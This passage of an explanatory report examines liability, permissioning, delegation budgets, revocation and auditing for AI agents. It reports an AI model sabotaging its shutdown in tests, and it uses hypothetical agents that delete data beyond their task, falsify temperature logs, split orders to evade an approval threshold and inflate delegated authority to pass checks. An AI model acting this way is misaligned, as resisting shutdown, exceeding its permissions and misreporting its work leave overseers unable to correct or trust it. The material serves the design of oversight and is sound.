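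Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to extend this to AI agents. One is to require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or organisation accountable for everything it does. The contractor would then owe the retailer \$50,000, whether or not she could have foreseen what the copy would do. The other is to let the agent itself sue and be sued, which requires it to have assets a court can seize.

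Making one person accountable for everything departs from existing law. Few areas of law make people pay for events they could neither foresee nor prevent, and even strict product liability has exceptions. A human principal also normally answers only for acts within the agent's authority. Hadfield and Koh note that this limit is hard to apply when an instruction is as general as "go make \$1 million".

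### How many agents were there?

A register of agents works only if it is clear what counts as one agent. The contractor registered one agent, but that agent and a copy of it were both running when the records disappeared. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains why it is hard to say whether such a copy is a separate agent.

A copy might share only the original's model, or also its instructions and its entire conversation so far. It might exist for only a minute, long before the retailer notices the damage. If there were seventeen copies, they might all pursue one goal or work against each other. The copy might have consulted a model from another company, so that neither model alone made the decision. The original might add the copy's findings to its own memory, so that the two agents seem to merge. Even an agent that never copies itself can have its model, instructions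 and memories replaced until nothing of the original is left. Inspecting a model's internal workings doesn't settle the matter, because researchers can't yet read its goals from them.

Arbel and colleagues argue that the right way to count agents depends on the purpose. Holding a person accountable requires only thin identity, their term for connecting every act to a human principal. Both programs lead back to the contractor, so for this purpose it doesn't matter whether they are one agent or two. Thick identity is more demanding because it requires dividing AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can deter the units themselves.

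Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate thick identity. Whenever either of them misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, punishing only one still doesn't work, because the other carries on. The law then has to punish both. Fining the contractor's copy would likewise achieve nothing if the program that made the decision gave no weight to what happened to the copy.

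Evidence on whether models do care is limited. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added to the instructions that the computer held the model's only copy, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. It may equally show that a dramatic sentence in the instructions changes what a model does.

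### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, as a way to avoid counting agents. An A-corp is a company that people own and AI systems run. It can hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name.

If the contractor used an A-corp, she would give her agent the A-corp's master key. The agent could then issue its copy a token, a limited digital permission, to work in the warehouse's database. The warehouse would check each act's digital signature against a public registry, which Arbel and colleagues expect to take about 100 to 300 milliseconds. If the copy used a valid token, the law would treat the deletion as the A-corp's own act, whether or not the copy counts as the same agent as the original. The A-corp couldn't defend itself by saying that a subordinate exceeded its instructions. It would owe the retailer \$50,000,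 but the contractor, as its owner, would normally lose no more than she had invested in it.

Unlike AgentCity, the A-corp needs no blockchain. Arbel and colleagues consider blockchain's usual features a drawback, because its designers wanted systems that work anonymously and without governments, whereas an A-corp exists so that governments can find the people behind agents. An A-corp would need new law in places such as Delaware, which requires company directors to be human. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that make decisions through an algorithm.

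Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to solve the problem of thick identity without anyone having to look inside the agents. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the agent with the master key has a reason to share control only with programs that have the same goals. If it chooses badly, the other programs spend the A-corp's money on their own projects until the A-corp can't pay for the computing power it runs on. The A-corps that survive should therefore behave like a single agent with coherent goals.

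This argument depends on agents caring about what they will be able to do later. A copy that exists for an hour to finish one task may lose nothing if the A-corp goes bankrupt the following week. And until competition removes a badly run A-corp, its mistakes harm people like the retailer.

Voluntary registration wouldn't have helped the retailer either, because it never dealt with the copy and so couldn't ask for its credentials. For this reason, among others, Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them. They suggest joint liability as one penalty for businesses that don't check. If the copy had been unregistered and the warehouse had let it in anyway, the warehouse might owe the retailer money too.

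### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Technical credentials can prove that the copy had permission to enter the database, but not that whoever gave the permission had the legal right to do so. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "legal attribution gap". The gap applies to gains as well as losses, so if the copy had produced a valuable dataset instead of deleting one, it would be just as unclear who owned the new data.

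Their answer, dated November 2026, is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. It treats an AI agent as a registered object, not as a person, and it has several connected parts:

- An independent registry lists AI systems and sets of data, and ties each of them to one or more identified legal persons.
- Each listed object has "smart legal instruments", such as contracts with terms that software can apply. Cryptography attaches them to the object.
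- Software evaluates the instruments while the agent is working, so that the check happens at the time of each act and not months later in court.
- A legal context clause can bring the relevant legislation, regulations and court decisions into that check, as they stand at that moment.
- Revocation ends an agent's authority to act, which Blycha and colleagues describe as a "legal kill switch".

The scheme's definition of an AI agent expressly includes a copy that an agent makes of itself, so the contractor couldn't argue that the copy wasn't covered.

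In such a registry, the registrar can hold the identity of the responsible legal person, while a counterparty learns only what the agent presents, such as a valid registration and the limits of its authority. Arbel and colleagues compare a similar arrangement for A-corps to a card payment, where the shop learns that the card is valid and only the bank knows whose it is. The warehouse could let the copy in without knowing the contractor's name, and the retailer could obtain the name later through the courts. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Arbel and colleagues' demand that the ownership of A-corps be public record, since a counterparty could then look up the owner.

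The hardest part of AULA is probably turning law into something that software can check. A spending limit is easy to check, but "take reasonable care of other companies' data" requires a judgement about meaning, and a program that makes thousands of such judgements a day will get some of them wrong. AULA allows both exact rules and judgements about meaning. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and empirical validation among the open questions, so the case for AULA currently rests on argument rather than tests.

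AULA would identify the contractor as the person responsible for the copy, but her contracts and local law would determine how much she owes. Blycha and colleagues say it is an open legal question whether people who deploy agents should be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care.

### Who pays the \$50,000?

Suppose the contractor has \$25,000 in all, including \$5,000 that she has set aside for her agent's business. The importer and the company that developed the agent's model can both afford to pay. For shared liability, suppose also that a court gives the developer and the contractor 40% each and the importer 20%. The retailer's chances then look like this:

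| Proposal | Who owes the money | What the retailer can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent IDs and identity binding | Left to other law | Depends on that law |
| Registration with one fully accountable person | The contractor | \$25,000 |
| AULA | Left to contracts and ordinary law | Depends on that law |
| Agency law | The contractor, and the importer if it was careless | \$25,000, or \$50,000 if the importer is liable |
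| Shared liability | Developer \$20,000, contractor \$20,000, importer \$10,000 | \$50,000 |
| Limited legal personality, as in an A-corp | The A-corp | \$5,000, or \$25,000 if a court makes the contractor pay too |

The retailer does best under shared liability, but only because the example includes two defendants who can pay. The three legal answers also give different parties a reason to prevent the next loss.

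### The principal pays

Agency law, the set of rules for people who act on behalf of others, doesn't fit AI agents exactly. It defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and an AI agent isn't a legal person. But a court can reach a similar result by treating the program as its owner's tool. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements and lost.

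The best argument for making the principal pay is that she can reduce the risk. A contractor, for example, chooses her agent, earns money from it and can switch it off. If she has to pay for the damage it does, she has a reason to pick a safer agent and monitor it.

The importer is further from the harm. Under the American rules that Arbel and colleagues summarise, a principal pays for acts that she authorised or later approved, for what employees do in the course of their work, and for her own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. The importer didn't authorise the deletion, and an independent contractor isn't an employee, so the importer probably owes the retailer nothing unless it was careless. It might have been careless if its agent chose the cheapest bidder without checking anything else, but a court would have to decide whether a bad choice by software counts as carelessness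 by the company.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses agency law to describe the problem but doubts that its traditional remedies are enough. Principals normally control their agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may fail when agents make decisions that nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale that nobody can follow. He concludes that liability rules need new technical and legal infrastructure.

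Blycha and colleagues offer a good answer to the worry about unforeseeable acts. The law usually asks whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. In published incidents, agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, so people who deploy agents ought to know that this can happen. It's enough that the contractor could have foreseen that an agent with database access might delete the wrong thing, even if she couldn't have foreseen that hers would delete a garden retailer's orders. This argument is weaker against the importer, which didn't know that the copy existed.

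The main objection is that the principal may not be able to pay. The contractor can cover only \$25,000 of the \$50,000 loss, which also gives her less reason to be careful. Suppose she knew the loss would happen unless she bought a \$30,000 backup system. The system would be worth buying to prevent the full loss, but she would be better off without it because she can't lose more than \$25,000. The usual reply is to require insurance, as for drivers. The insurer pays the retailer and charges careless contractors more. To set its prices, it needs to know which agents caused which losses, so it depends on the same records as the courts.

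### Everyone pays a share

Shared liability is based on the fact that no single party controlled everything that went wrong. The developer trained the model, the contractor deployed it and gave it access to the warehouse, and the importer, as the user, set the task and the budget. If the model tends to delete records it doesn't recognise, the developer can retrain it but the contractor can't.

Courts have begun to look beyond the business that uses an AI system. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a company using AI to screen job applicants acted as the employers' agent. Under the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when deciding whether it is defective. But the directive compensates only individuals, so it wouldn't help a retailer that is a company. In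 November 2026 the State of California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face incident. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The case could clarify how much care a developer owes to strangers.

Splitting liability can spread blame too thinly. The developer can blame the contractor's instructions, the contractor can blame the model, and the importer can blame the other two. The retailer may have to win a dispute with each of them to recover its loss. Fixed shares also weaken the contractor's incentive to take precautions, just as her lack of money does. If she will never owe more than \$20,000, she still has no reason to spend \$30,000 on backups.

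Joint and several liability addresses much of this. Under this rule, the retailer can collect the whole \$50,000 from any one of the liable parties, which then has to recover the others' shares. The defendants therefore bear the risk that one of them can't pay. Courts can also set the shares according to fault, so that a contractor who skipped an obvious precaution pays more. But victims will tend to sue the richest party, which will often be the developer. The developer may then raise its prices or refuse to serve small contractors, including careful ones.

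### The agent pays

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An agent could sign contracts and be sued without having a vote, and without anyone claiming that it is conscious. The paper's model is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it if nobody comes forward to pay, since shipowners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

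Arbel and colleagues have a more general argument for holding agents liable. When a shop worker commits murder for private reasons, the law punishes the worker, because the shop often couldn't have known about the crime or prevented it. The contractor may also have taken every reasonable precaution. If agents make their own decisions in pursuit of their own goals, a penalty that interferes with those goals should change their decisions. To persuade sceptics, they have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changes in legal incentives. But Hadfield and Koh cite research that questions whether such models have stable preferences, and an agent is hard to deter if its goals change with the wording of a question.

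Owners could use A-corps to shield themselves from liability. The contractor could put \$5,000 into an A-corp, send it to do the risky work and keep the other \$20,000 safe. Arbel and colleagues reply that owners can still be liable. Registration ties the A-corp to its owner, and courts can "pierce the veil", making the owner pay personally, if she gave the company too little money, mixed its funds with her own or used it for fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongful act or negligently built a harmful system is liable anyway. If this isn't enough, they would accept unlimited liability.

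They are probably too optimistic about veil piercing. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that they cite, the owner of a taxi fleet had allegedly divided it among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that this wasn't enough by itself to make him pay personally for an accident. Dividing a business among ten A-corps would be far easier. And when only \$20,000 is at stake, the retailer's legal costs could exceed what it recovers. Requiring every A-corp to hold a minimum level of capital or insurance would protect the retailer better.

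Seizing an agent is also less effective than arresting a ship, which works because a ship is valuable and can only be in one port at a time. If a court seizes one copy of a program, other copies can keep running, and nobody will pay much for the seized copy at auction. The court would do better to seize the money in the agent's account, if it has any. So legal personality is most useful for agents that have funds but no owner a court can find. The contractor's agent has an owner, and letting it answer in her place would cost the retailer up to \$20,000.

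## What is an agent allowed to do, and who decides?

Liability rules apply after a loss, while permissions can prevent one. The contractor's agent and its copy could reach the garden retailer's orders only because their login gave them access to the warehouse's whole database.

Permissioning means deciding and enforcing which actions an agent may take, with what resources and for how long. Much of the work is closing the gap between what an agent can technically access and what somebody has authorised it to do. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to treat system access and actual authority as separate, and to back up written instructions with technical safeguards.

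The gap often starts when someone lends an agent their own login for convenience. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned against this in August 2026, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*. A shared login makes it harder to tell who acted, and it lets the agent do everything the person can. The agent may also find credentials that someone left exposed and use them to gain more access. NIST noted that identity systems have had many of these problems for decades.

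### The parts of a permission

Suppose a small theatre gives its agent \$1,000 to promote a new play. A complete permission might look like this:

| Part | The theatre's choice | What the payment service checks |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | A digital token tied to the agent's secret key | Did the holder of that key sign the request? |
| Scope | Advertising and printing for this play | Is the purchase of this kind? |
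| Spending limit | \$1,000 in total | Is enough of the budget left? |
| Expiry | Opening night | Is it still before that date? |
| Approval threshold | \$250 for a single purchase | If it costs more, has the manager agreed? |
| Revocation | The manager can withdraw the permission at any time | Is the permission still in force? |

If the agent orders \$180 of online advertisements, the payment service checks every row and pays only if none fails. Because the token is tied to a key, a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key.

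These checks have to run outside the agent. An instruction to spend no more than \$1,000 limits what the agent is authorized to spend, but the agent can still exceed that amount unless the payment service blocks it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the surrounding software keeps the running totals, which the agent cannot change.

### Signed mandates and card credentials

Companies have begun to build payment systems of this kind. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, puts a buyer's instructions into signed documents called mandates. A buyer who is present signs a mandate for the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs a mandate that sets conditions, such as a price limit and a deadline. Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token issued for the agent to use. Visa's Trusted Agent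 Protocol lets approved agents sign their requests, so that shops can tell these agents from unknown bots.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists what market participants need to know once agents can pay: who authorised the action, what mandate constrained it, which counterparty the agent selected, whether the service arrived and how to reconstruct events later. A signed mandate helps most with the first two, but it doesn't improve the buyer's instructions. If the theatre's manager signs "promote the play however you like, up to \$1,000", the mandate proves that she agreed to almost any kind of promotion within that budget.

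### No agent can hand down more than it has

The theatre's agent will probably hire other agents, and each of them needs a permission too. The central rule is that no agent may pass on more authority than it holds. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets this out as a comparison between a parent grant and a child grant:

- the child's permissions and scope lie within the parent's
- the child expires no later than the parent
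- the budgets of all the children together do not exceed what the parent has left

The agent gives \$600 to a sub-agent that buys online advertisements and \$300 to one that orders posters. A third sub-agent then asks for \$200 for a radio spot:

600 + 300 = 900, which leaves 1,000 − 900 = 100

200 > 100, so the request must fail.

The \$200 request must fail even though it is well below \$1,000, and even if the other two sub-agents have spent nothing yet. A system that compared each request separately with the original limit would approve all three and hand out \$1,100. This mistake is possible in some real designs, such as the Agent Identity Protocol, which carries a budget ceiling in each token. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that the ceiling is not a running balance, so other software has to add up the spending.

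The software also has to check the balance and deduct the money in one step. Otherwise, if two sub-agents asked for the last \$100 at the same moment, the software could read the balance twice before changing it and give both of them the money. The theatre's agent can still offer the radio agent \$100, take back unspent money from the poster agent or ask the manager for a larger grant.

Scopes are harder to compare than budgets. *AOS* gives an example in which one scope is clearly narrower: permission to read one customer's case, compared with permission to read all support records. It is less clear whether paying a popular student to post about the play counts as "advertising". Software can enforce the rule only if somebody has defined which scopes contain which others, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) acknowledges that this ordering is specific to each field. Two companies may well define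 it differently. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that several proposals call for authority to narrow at each hand-off, but describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

### Payments that nobody can confirm

A running balance can still go wrong when messages get lost. Zhu and Wang describe a grant that covers two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its payment too, but the reply never arrives. After waiting, the controlling software treats A as having failed and returns A's allowance to the pool. B uses that allowance to make a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through. Three payments have been made under a grant for two, although each step looked reasonable at the time.

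Their remedy is to keep doubtful money on hold. Every unit of the budget must always be in exactly one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Suppose the theatre's advertising agent has spent \$250 and is waiting to hear whether a payment of \$150 went through. Of the total \$1,000, the theatre's books then show \$600 available across all the agents, \$250 committed and \$150 quarantined. The \$150 becomes available again only when there is proof that the payment did not go through. If nobody can find out whether it did, the theatre writes off the \$150.

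This protects the limit but can leave useful money frozen. It also means an agent cut off from the network can safely spend only what it received beforehand. Zhu and Wang prove that the limit holds if, among other conditions, every payment passes through a gateway that follows the protocol. An agent with a second way to pay would break that condition.

### What revocation has to reach

Suppose the play's lead actor falls ill and the manager revokes the first grant. The advertising agent has already passed \$100 of its \$600 to an agent that edits video. Revoking the grant must end the permissions of the main agent, the advertising and poster agents, and the video editor. The editor's permission ends too because it depends on the advertising agent's, which depends on the first grant.

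In practice this is difficult because work may already be under way. The advertising agent might have placed an order that runs automatically at midnight. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the obvious ways of stopping that order may not work. Shutting down the agent doesn't remove an order that another company has accepted, and revoking the agent's token doesn't help if nobody checks the token again at midnight. A cancel command in A2A, a widely used protocol for messages between agents, may not succeed.

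Zhu and Wang propose that the issuer retire the original grant and that every service that can complete a payment then block it separately. Each service reports what it accepted before the block, and the reports have to account for every message between services. The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate", and a missing report never counts as success. In their tests, a scheduled operation still went through in two runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one where only the issuer had withdrawn the grant. It failed in the two runs that also had a block at the receiving service. The method needs every service to cooperate, so the result is indeterminate if even one company reveals nothing about its pending orders.

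The design also avoids revoking too much. The poster agent may also be working for a neighbouring theatre under a separate permission. That job should continue, but the agent must not use it as a pretext to finish the cancelled one.

Expiry dates limit the damage when revocation is slow, but an agent can still do a lot before its token expires. If an agent performs 20 operations a second and its token has a minute left when a manager decides to revoke it, the agent can perform another 1,200 operations. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an analysis in which Parakhin favours limiting the number of operations an agent can perform before it must check its permission again. With a limit of ten, the agent could perform at most ten operations after the manager's decision, however fast it worked.

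### When the agent is copied, replaced or restored

Ordinary permission systems were built for people, so they don't account for an agent that copies itself partway through a job. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two modified successors. If each successor passes its own safety check and inherits the full allowance, the pair can spend 200 units. The successors can also combine their permissions in ways nobody intended. If one may read confidential data and the other may send messages outside the company, together they can leak the data.

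They propose a different rule for each kind of change:

- A copy splits the remaining budget and doesn't duplicate it.
- A replacement starts in the same step in which its predecessor stops. If these were separate steps, a crash in between could leave both able to spend.
- A restored version counts as a new agent and needs a new authorisation. If the theatre's agent has spent \$700 and a technician restores Monday's backup, the \$700 stays spent, even though the backup contains a balance of \$1,000.

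The prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, but its designers supplied those cases. It also doesn't verify a caller's identity, which a working system would have to do.

Splitting the budget is one possible rule, and software could enforce others. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney (2026) ran the same 64 route-planning tasks under three sets of rules. In the first, each copy was a new supplier with its own account. In the second, the original owner licensed the copied skill to temporary workers that had no accounts. In the third, the copy was a successor that inherited the original's commitments but not its balance. The technical work was identical each time, but the rules changed who owned the copy, who had to do the work and who got paid. Every task succeeded, so the simulation shows that all three arrangements can run, but not how they cope with failure.

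### Authority that grows on the way

Authority can shrink or grow when one system hands a job to another. It shrinks when the next system can identify the agent that contacted it but not the person who started the job. The receiving agent may then lack the access it needs, and an engineer may solve the problem by giving it a much broader login.

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests how well one design prevents enlargement of the original authorisation. The test used an invented medical claim that passed through a chain of four participants: a client, the patient's agent, the hospital's agent and the insurer's agent. Each request carried its immediate sender's signature and separate evidence of the original authorisation. The test covered 15 kinds of tampering, such as impersonating a sender, changing the beneficiary and replaying an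 old request.

The design rejected 14 of the 15 attacks tested. In the remaining one, the testers added the power to approve reimbursements to the authority that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent. The software checked that the right participants appeared in the right order, but it never compared the scope of authority at one step with the scope at the next, so it did not detect the increase. This test covered only one component. An outsider could not have carried out the attack on the whole system without the key that protects the evidence.

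A separate experiment is more worrying for an economy with many owners. The hospital's agent legitimately held the key that participants shared to protect the authorisation evidence. It raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000, produced new evidence with that key and passed every check, including the insurer's. The key proved that a member of the group had written the evidence, but not that the amount was still the one originally authorised. Donno and colleagues suggest preserving the originator's signature throughout the chain, or using tokens whose permissions intermediaries can only narrow.

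The full set of checks added a median of about 5 milliseconds of local processing, so speed is not a good reason to leave them out. That figure excludes network delays, though, and the chain was fixed in advance, whereas agents in an open market would choose their partners as they went.

Authority can grow even when no one is attacking the system. Tallam, who works at Kamiwaza AI, describes three faults in an enterprise AI platform already in use. In one, when the software failed to connect a user's session to a particular workspace, it silently fell back to a general login with wider access. In another, part of the platform reported success after the same kind of failure, so users thought they were working inside a closed workspace when they weren't. The engineers fixed this by making the platform refuse the request whenever the connection failed. Three faults in one platform can't show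 how common such errors are, but competent people introduced these while trying to keep a service running.

An authority record would help with several of these problems. It is a protected log of who granted which permission and of every legitimate change to it. If the patient had signed a record of €120, the insurer's agent could have compared the claim with it. A manager who wants to revoke a grant could look up every permission granted under it. But the record must restrict who in the chain can add entries, or the hospital's agent could change it as easily as it changed the evidence. It must also be accurate. In Tallam's example of false success, the audit record showed a delegation that had never taken place.

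### Official standards are at an early stage

NIST began work on this in February 2026, when *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The same month, NIST launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative. *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (Mondaq) predicts that it will produce voluntary guidelines. In March, an OpenID Foundation (2026) group told NIST that the identity and access systems that agents rely on were "still maturing".

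The February proposal drew more than 600 responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the ten design principles NIST published on 27 October. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should step in when the stakes are higher, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten principles.

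The project plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with worked examples. According to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE was still seeking comments in mid-November and had yet to publish a draft project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The February proposal left out external agents from untrusted sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. Leaving them out makes the project easier to carry out, but many counterparties in an agent economy will be such agents.

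### Can a person check every request?

Most of these designs rely on human approval for important decisions. This can work well. If the theatre's manager gets two requests a month and sees the seller, the price and the remaining budget, she can ask questions and refuse. She knows things the agent may not, such as that the local newspaper always gives the theatre a discount.

At 300 requests a day, the manager would have 96 seconds for each if she did nothing else for eight hours, or six seconds if she could spare only half an hour. @IT reports that NIST expects frequent requests to make people approve by reflex, much as people tire of repeated login confirmations. NIST also worries that relying too much on approvals weakens accountability. The log would record that she approved every purchase, even though she had read almost none of the requests.

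Many medical prescribing systems warn doctors when a drug may be unsafe but let them continue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many overrides may have been justified, because the systems also warned about minor risks. But a doctor who is usually right to dismiss warnings will be inclined to dismiss the next one, even if it is serious. The comparison with agents is indirect, since a doctor is defending her own decision, while the manager would be approving someone else's and may know less about it.

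The theatre's \$250 threshold keeps the number of requests down, but an agent can avoid it by splitting a \$600 order into three of \$200. It would be safer to apply the threshold to the total bought from the same seller within a week. NIST also points to an approach in which a person approves a "flight plan" beforehand and software stops the agent if it deviates. The manager then makes one careful decision instead of hundreds of hurried ones, though she has to foresee what the agent will need.

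Another option is to let a program approve routine actions. Tallam cites a test of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on deliberately ambiguous cases. The system missed 81.0% of the actions it should have caught, though ordinary requests should be easier to judge. Of the actions that changed something, 36.8% were file edits that never reached the checking program. A better checking program would not have caught these edits, and the designers could only prevent them by restricting what the agent could reach.

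## Who audits the agents, and who checks the auditors?

A permission system can block only what passes through it, so somebody also has to check what agents did. Suppose a fish exporter's agent agrees to pay a haulier's agent \$2,000 to move a load of salmon overnight at no more than 2 °C. The refrigeration fails for four hours, but the haulier's agent records 2 °C all night and collects the money.

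Software might have caught this during the night, or an investigator might find it in the records a week later. An outside auditor might examine the company that built the haulier's agent. These audits cover different things, and the auditors' powers differ even more:

| Kind of audit | What the auditor examines | Who does it | What the auditor can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring | Each action as it happens | Software run by a marketplace or payment service | A stop to a payment or task |
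| Examination of records | Logs, messages and payments, after the event | Investigators or judges | In AgentCity, penalties or the end of a job. METR, after the Hugging Face incident, could only report |
| Outside audit of a company | Its safety procedures and whether it follows them | An independent firm | Under Illinois law, nothing. The auditor reports and recommends |

### Watching agents at work

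The exporter could tell its own agent to supervise the haulier's, but supervision is difficult. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) give three reasons in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. Each agent works from its own limited store of text, so a supervisor doesn't see what the other agent has read. The supervisor can't tell how a model will behave by reading its numerical parameters. And when an agent explains a decision, it typically composes the explanation afterwards. Rauba and colleagues describe a supervisor that assigned the work itself. The exporter's position is worse because the other agent belongs to the haulier, which may refuse to show anything.

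They suggest changing the incentives as well as watching more closely. In their example, an employer can't see how hard a gold miner works. The mine yields either \$2,000 or \$500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three. On a fixed wage, the miner doesn't work hard, and the employer can expect \$1,000. If the employer instead pays \$100 for each \$2,000 find, the miner works hard, and the employer can expect about \$1,433 after paying the miner, without having to watch. The exporter could likewise pay only for salmon that arrives fresh. But then somebody has to judge whether it is fresh, and a buyer who wants a discount has a reason to call it spoiled.

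AgentCity relies more on monitoring. The two programs that score an agent's behaviour turn each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They measure how far this is from the average of the agent's last 20 tasks, and freeze the task if both find a difference of more than two standard deviations. This detects behaviour that is unusual for that agent, so an agent that has falsified temperatures from its first day looks normal. Scoring also doesn't begin until an agent has finished five tasks.

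Honest agents will sometimes look unusual too. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, expect false alarms on about 2.3% of normal outputs if the distances follow a bell curve, which they haven't yet checked. Three freezes within 20 minutes halt the whole job, so a saboteur could stop a competitor's work by provoking three odd-looking outputs. Their main defence is to allow agents with a good reputation up to six freezes. They would also double the counting period after each halt, but this seems to help the saboteur, who would then have 40 minutes to provoke the next three.

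After an agent is frozen, AgentCity saves a sealed copy of its messages, its tool calls and the text it was working from. The human adjudicators can then declare a false alarm, let the agent resume with clearer instructions, give the task to another agent or end the job.

### What a tamper-evident log proves

Records are useful to an investigator only if nobody has rewritten them. A tamper-evident log makes rewriting visible with digital fingerprints, short codes that change if the underlying data changes. AgentCity arranges these fingerprints in a Merkle tree. Software pairs the fingerprints of the log entries, takes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats this until one is left, called the root. The agent posts the root on the public ledger. Anyone can then check one of 1,024 entries against the root using ten other fingerprints, without reading the rest of the log.

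A tamper-evident log shows that nobody altered a record after its fingerprint went on the ledger, but not that the record was true or complete. If the haulier's agent had recorded 9 °C at three in the morning and changed it to 2 °C the next day, the root would no longer match. But the agent wrote 2 °C in the first place, so the root matches. It would also match if the agent had written nothing between one and five o'clock. AgentCity lists completeness among its assumptions.

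An intruder could also rewrite the log before its fingerprint reaches the ledger. To save money, the planned AgentCity experiments would record fingerprints there only at intervals, leaving the tasks finished in each interval exposed. A job that finishes a task every five seconds and records a fingerprint every ten seconds exposes two tasks at a time. A larger job that finishes a task every two seconds and records a fingerprint every minute exposes 30.

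At several points in a job, AgentCity's software compares the ledger with the records of the computers that did the work, and suspends the job if they disagree. This would expose a missing or altered entry, but not a false temperature, which would appear in both places. The exporter would learn more by putting its own thermometer in one of the crates. An investigator can generally trust a log more if someone with opposing interests kept another log of the same events.

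### Reporting an incident and undoing it

Chan and colleagues propose two further tools for use after something goes wrong. Incident reporting lets people, and agents that deal with other agents, report the problem. Rollbacks void or undo an agent's actions. In their example of a company run by agents, a manager could easily reverse a mistaken change to employees' pay or to the handling of internal data. They note that rollbacks would help even if few others adopted them, whereas agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them.

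A report helps only if it reaches someone who will act on it. OpenAI's staff had an alert about their agents' message board but let the evaluation continue. In an agent market, it may be unclear who should receive the report. The exporter could complain to the haulier, the marketplace or the company that built the haulier's agent, and each might reasonably think one of the others was responsible.

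Some actions are much easier to reverse than others. If the marketplace still holds the \$2,000, it can return it. If the haulier has already spent \$600 of it on fuel, the fuel supplier has done nothing wrong and will want to keep its money, so a refund has to come out of the haulier's other funds. A company can restore deleted records from a backup if it has one. But nobody can make a competitor forget a secret price list that an agent sent by mistake. Even if a court cancels the salmon contract and awards damages, the customers who ate the spoiled fish will still be ill.

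Delaying the consequences of an action is safer than relying on reversing them. AgentCity keeps later tasks from using a result until the ledger has confirmed it. The delay is usually a couple of seconds, which is long enough for an automatic check but far too short for a person to notice that something is wrong.

Chan and colleagues treat when to undo an action as a separate question, and it is a hard one in a market. If the exporter could reverse any deal by saying that its agent had made a mistake, it could cancel whenever it found a cheaper haulier, and other agents would soon refuse to deal with it. But if it could never reverse a deal, one manipulated agent could cost it a lot of money. Someone independent has to decide whether the agent made a mistake or the exporter changed its mind, and that person needs the same logs, which have the same weaknesses.

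### What Illinois requires of developers

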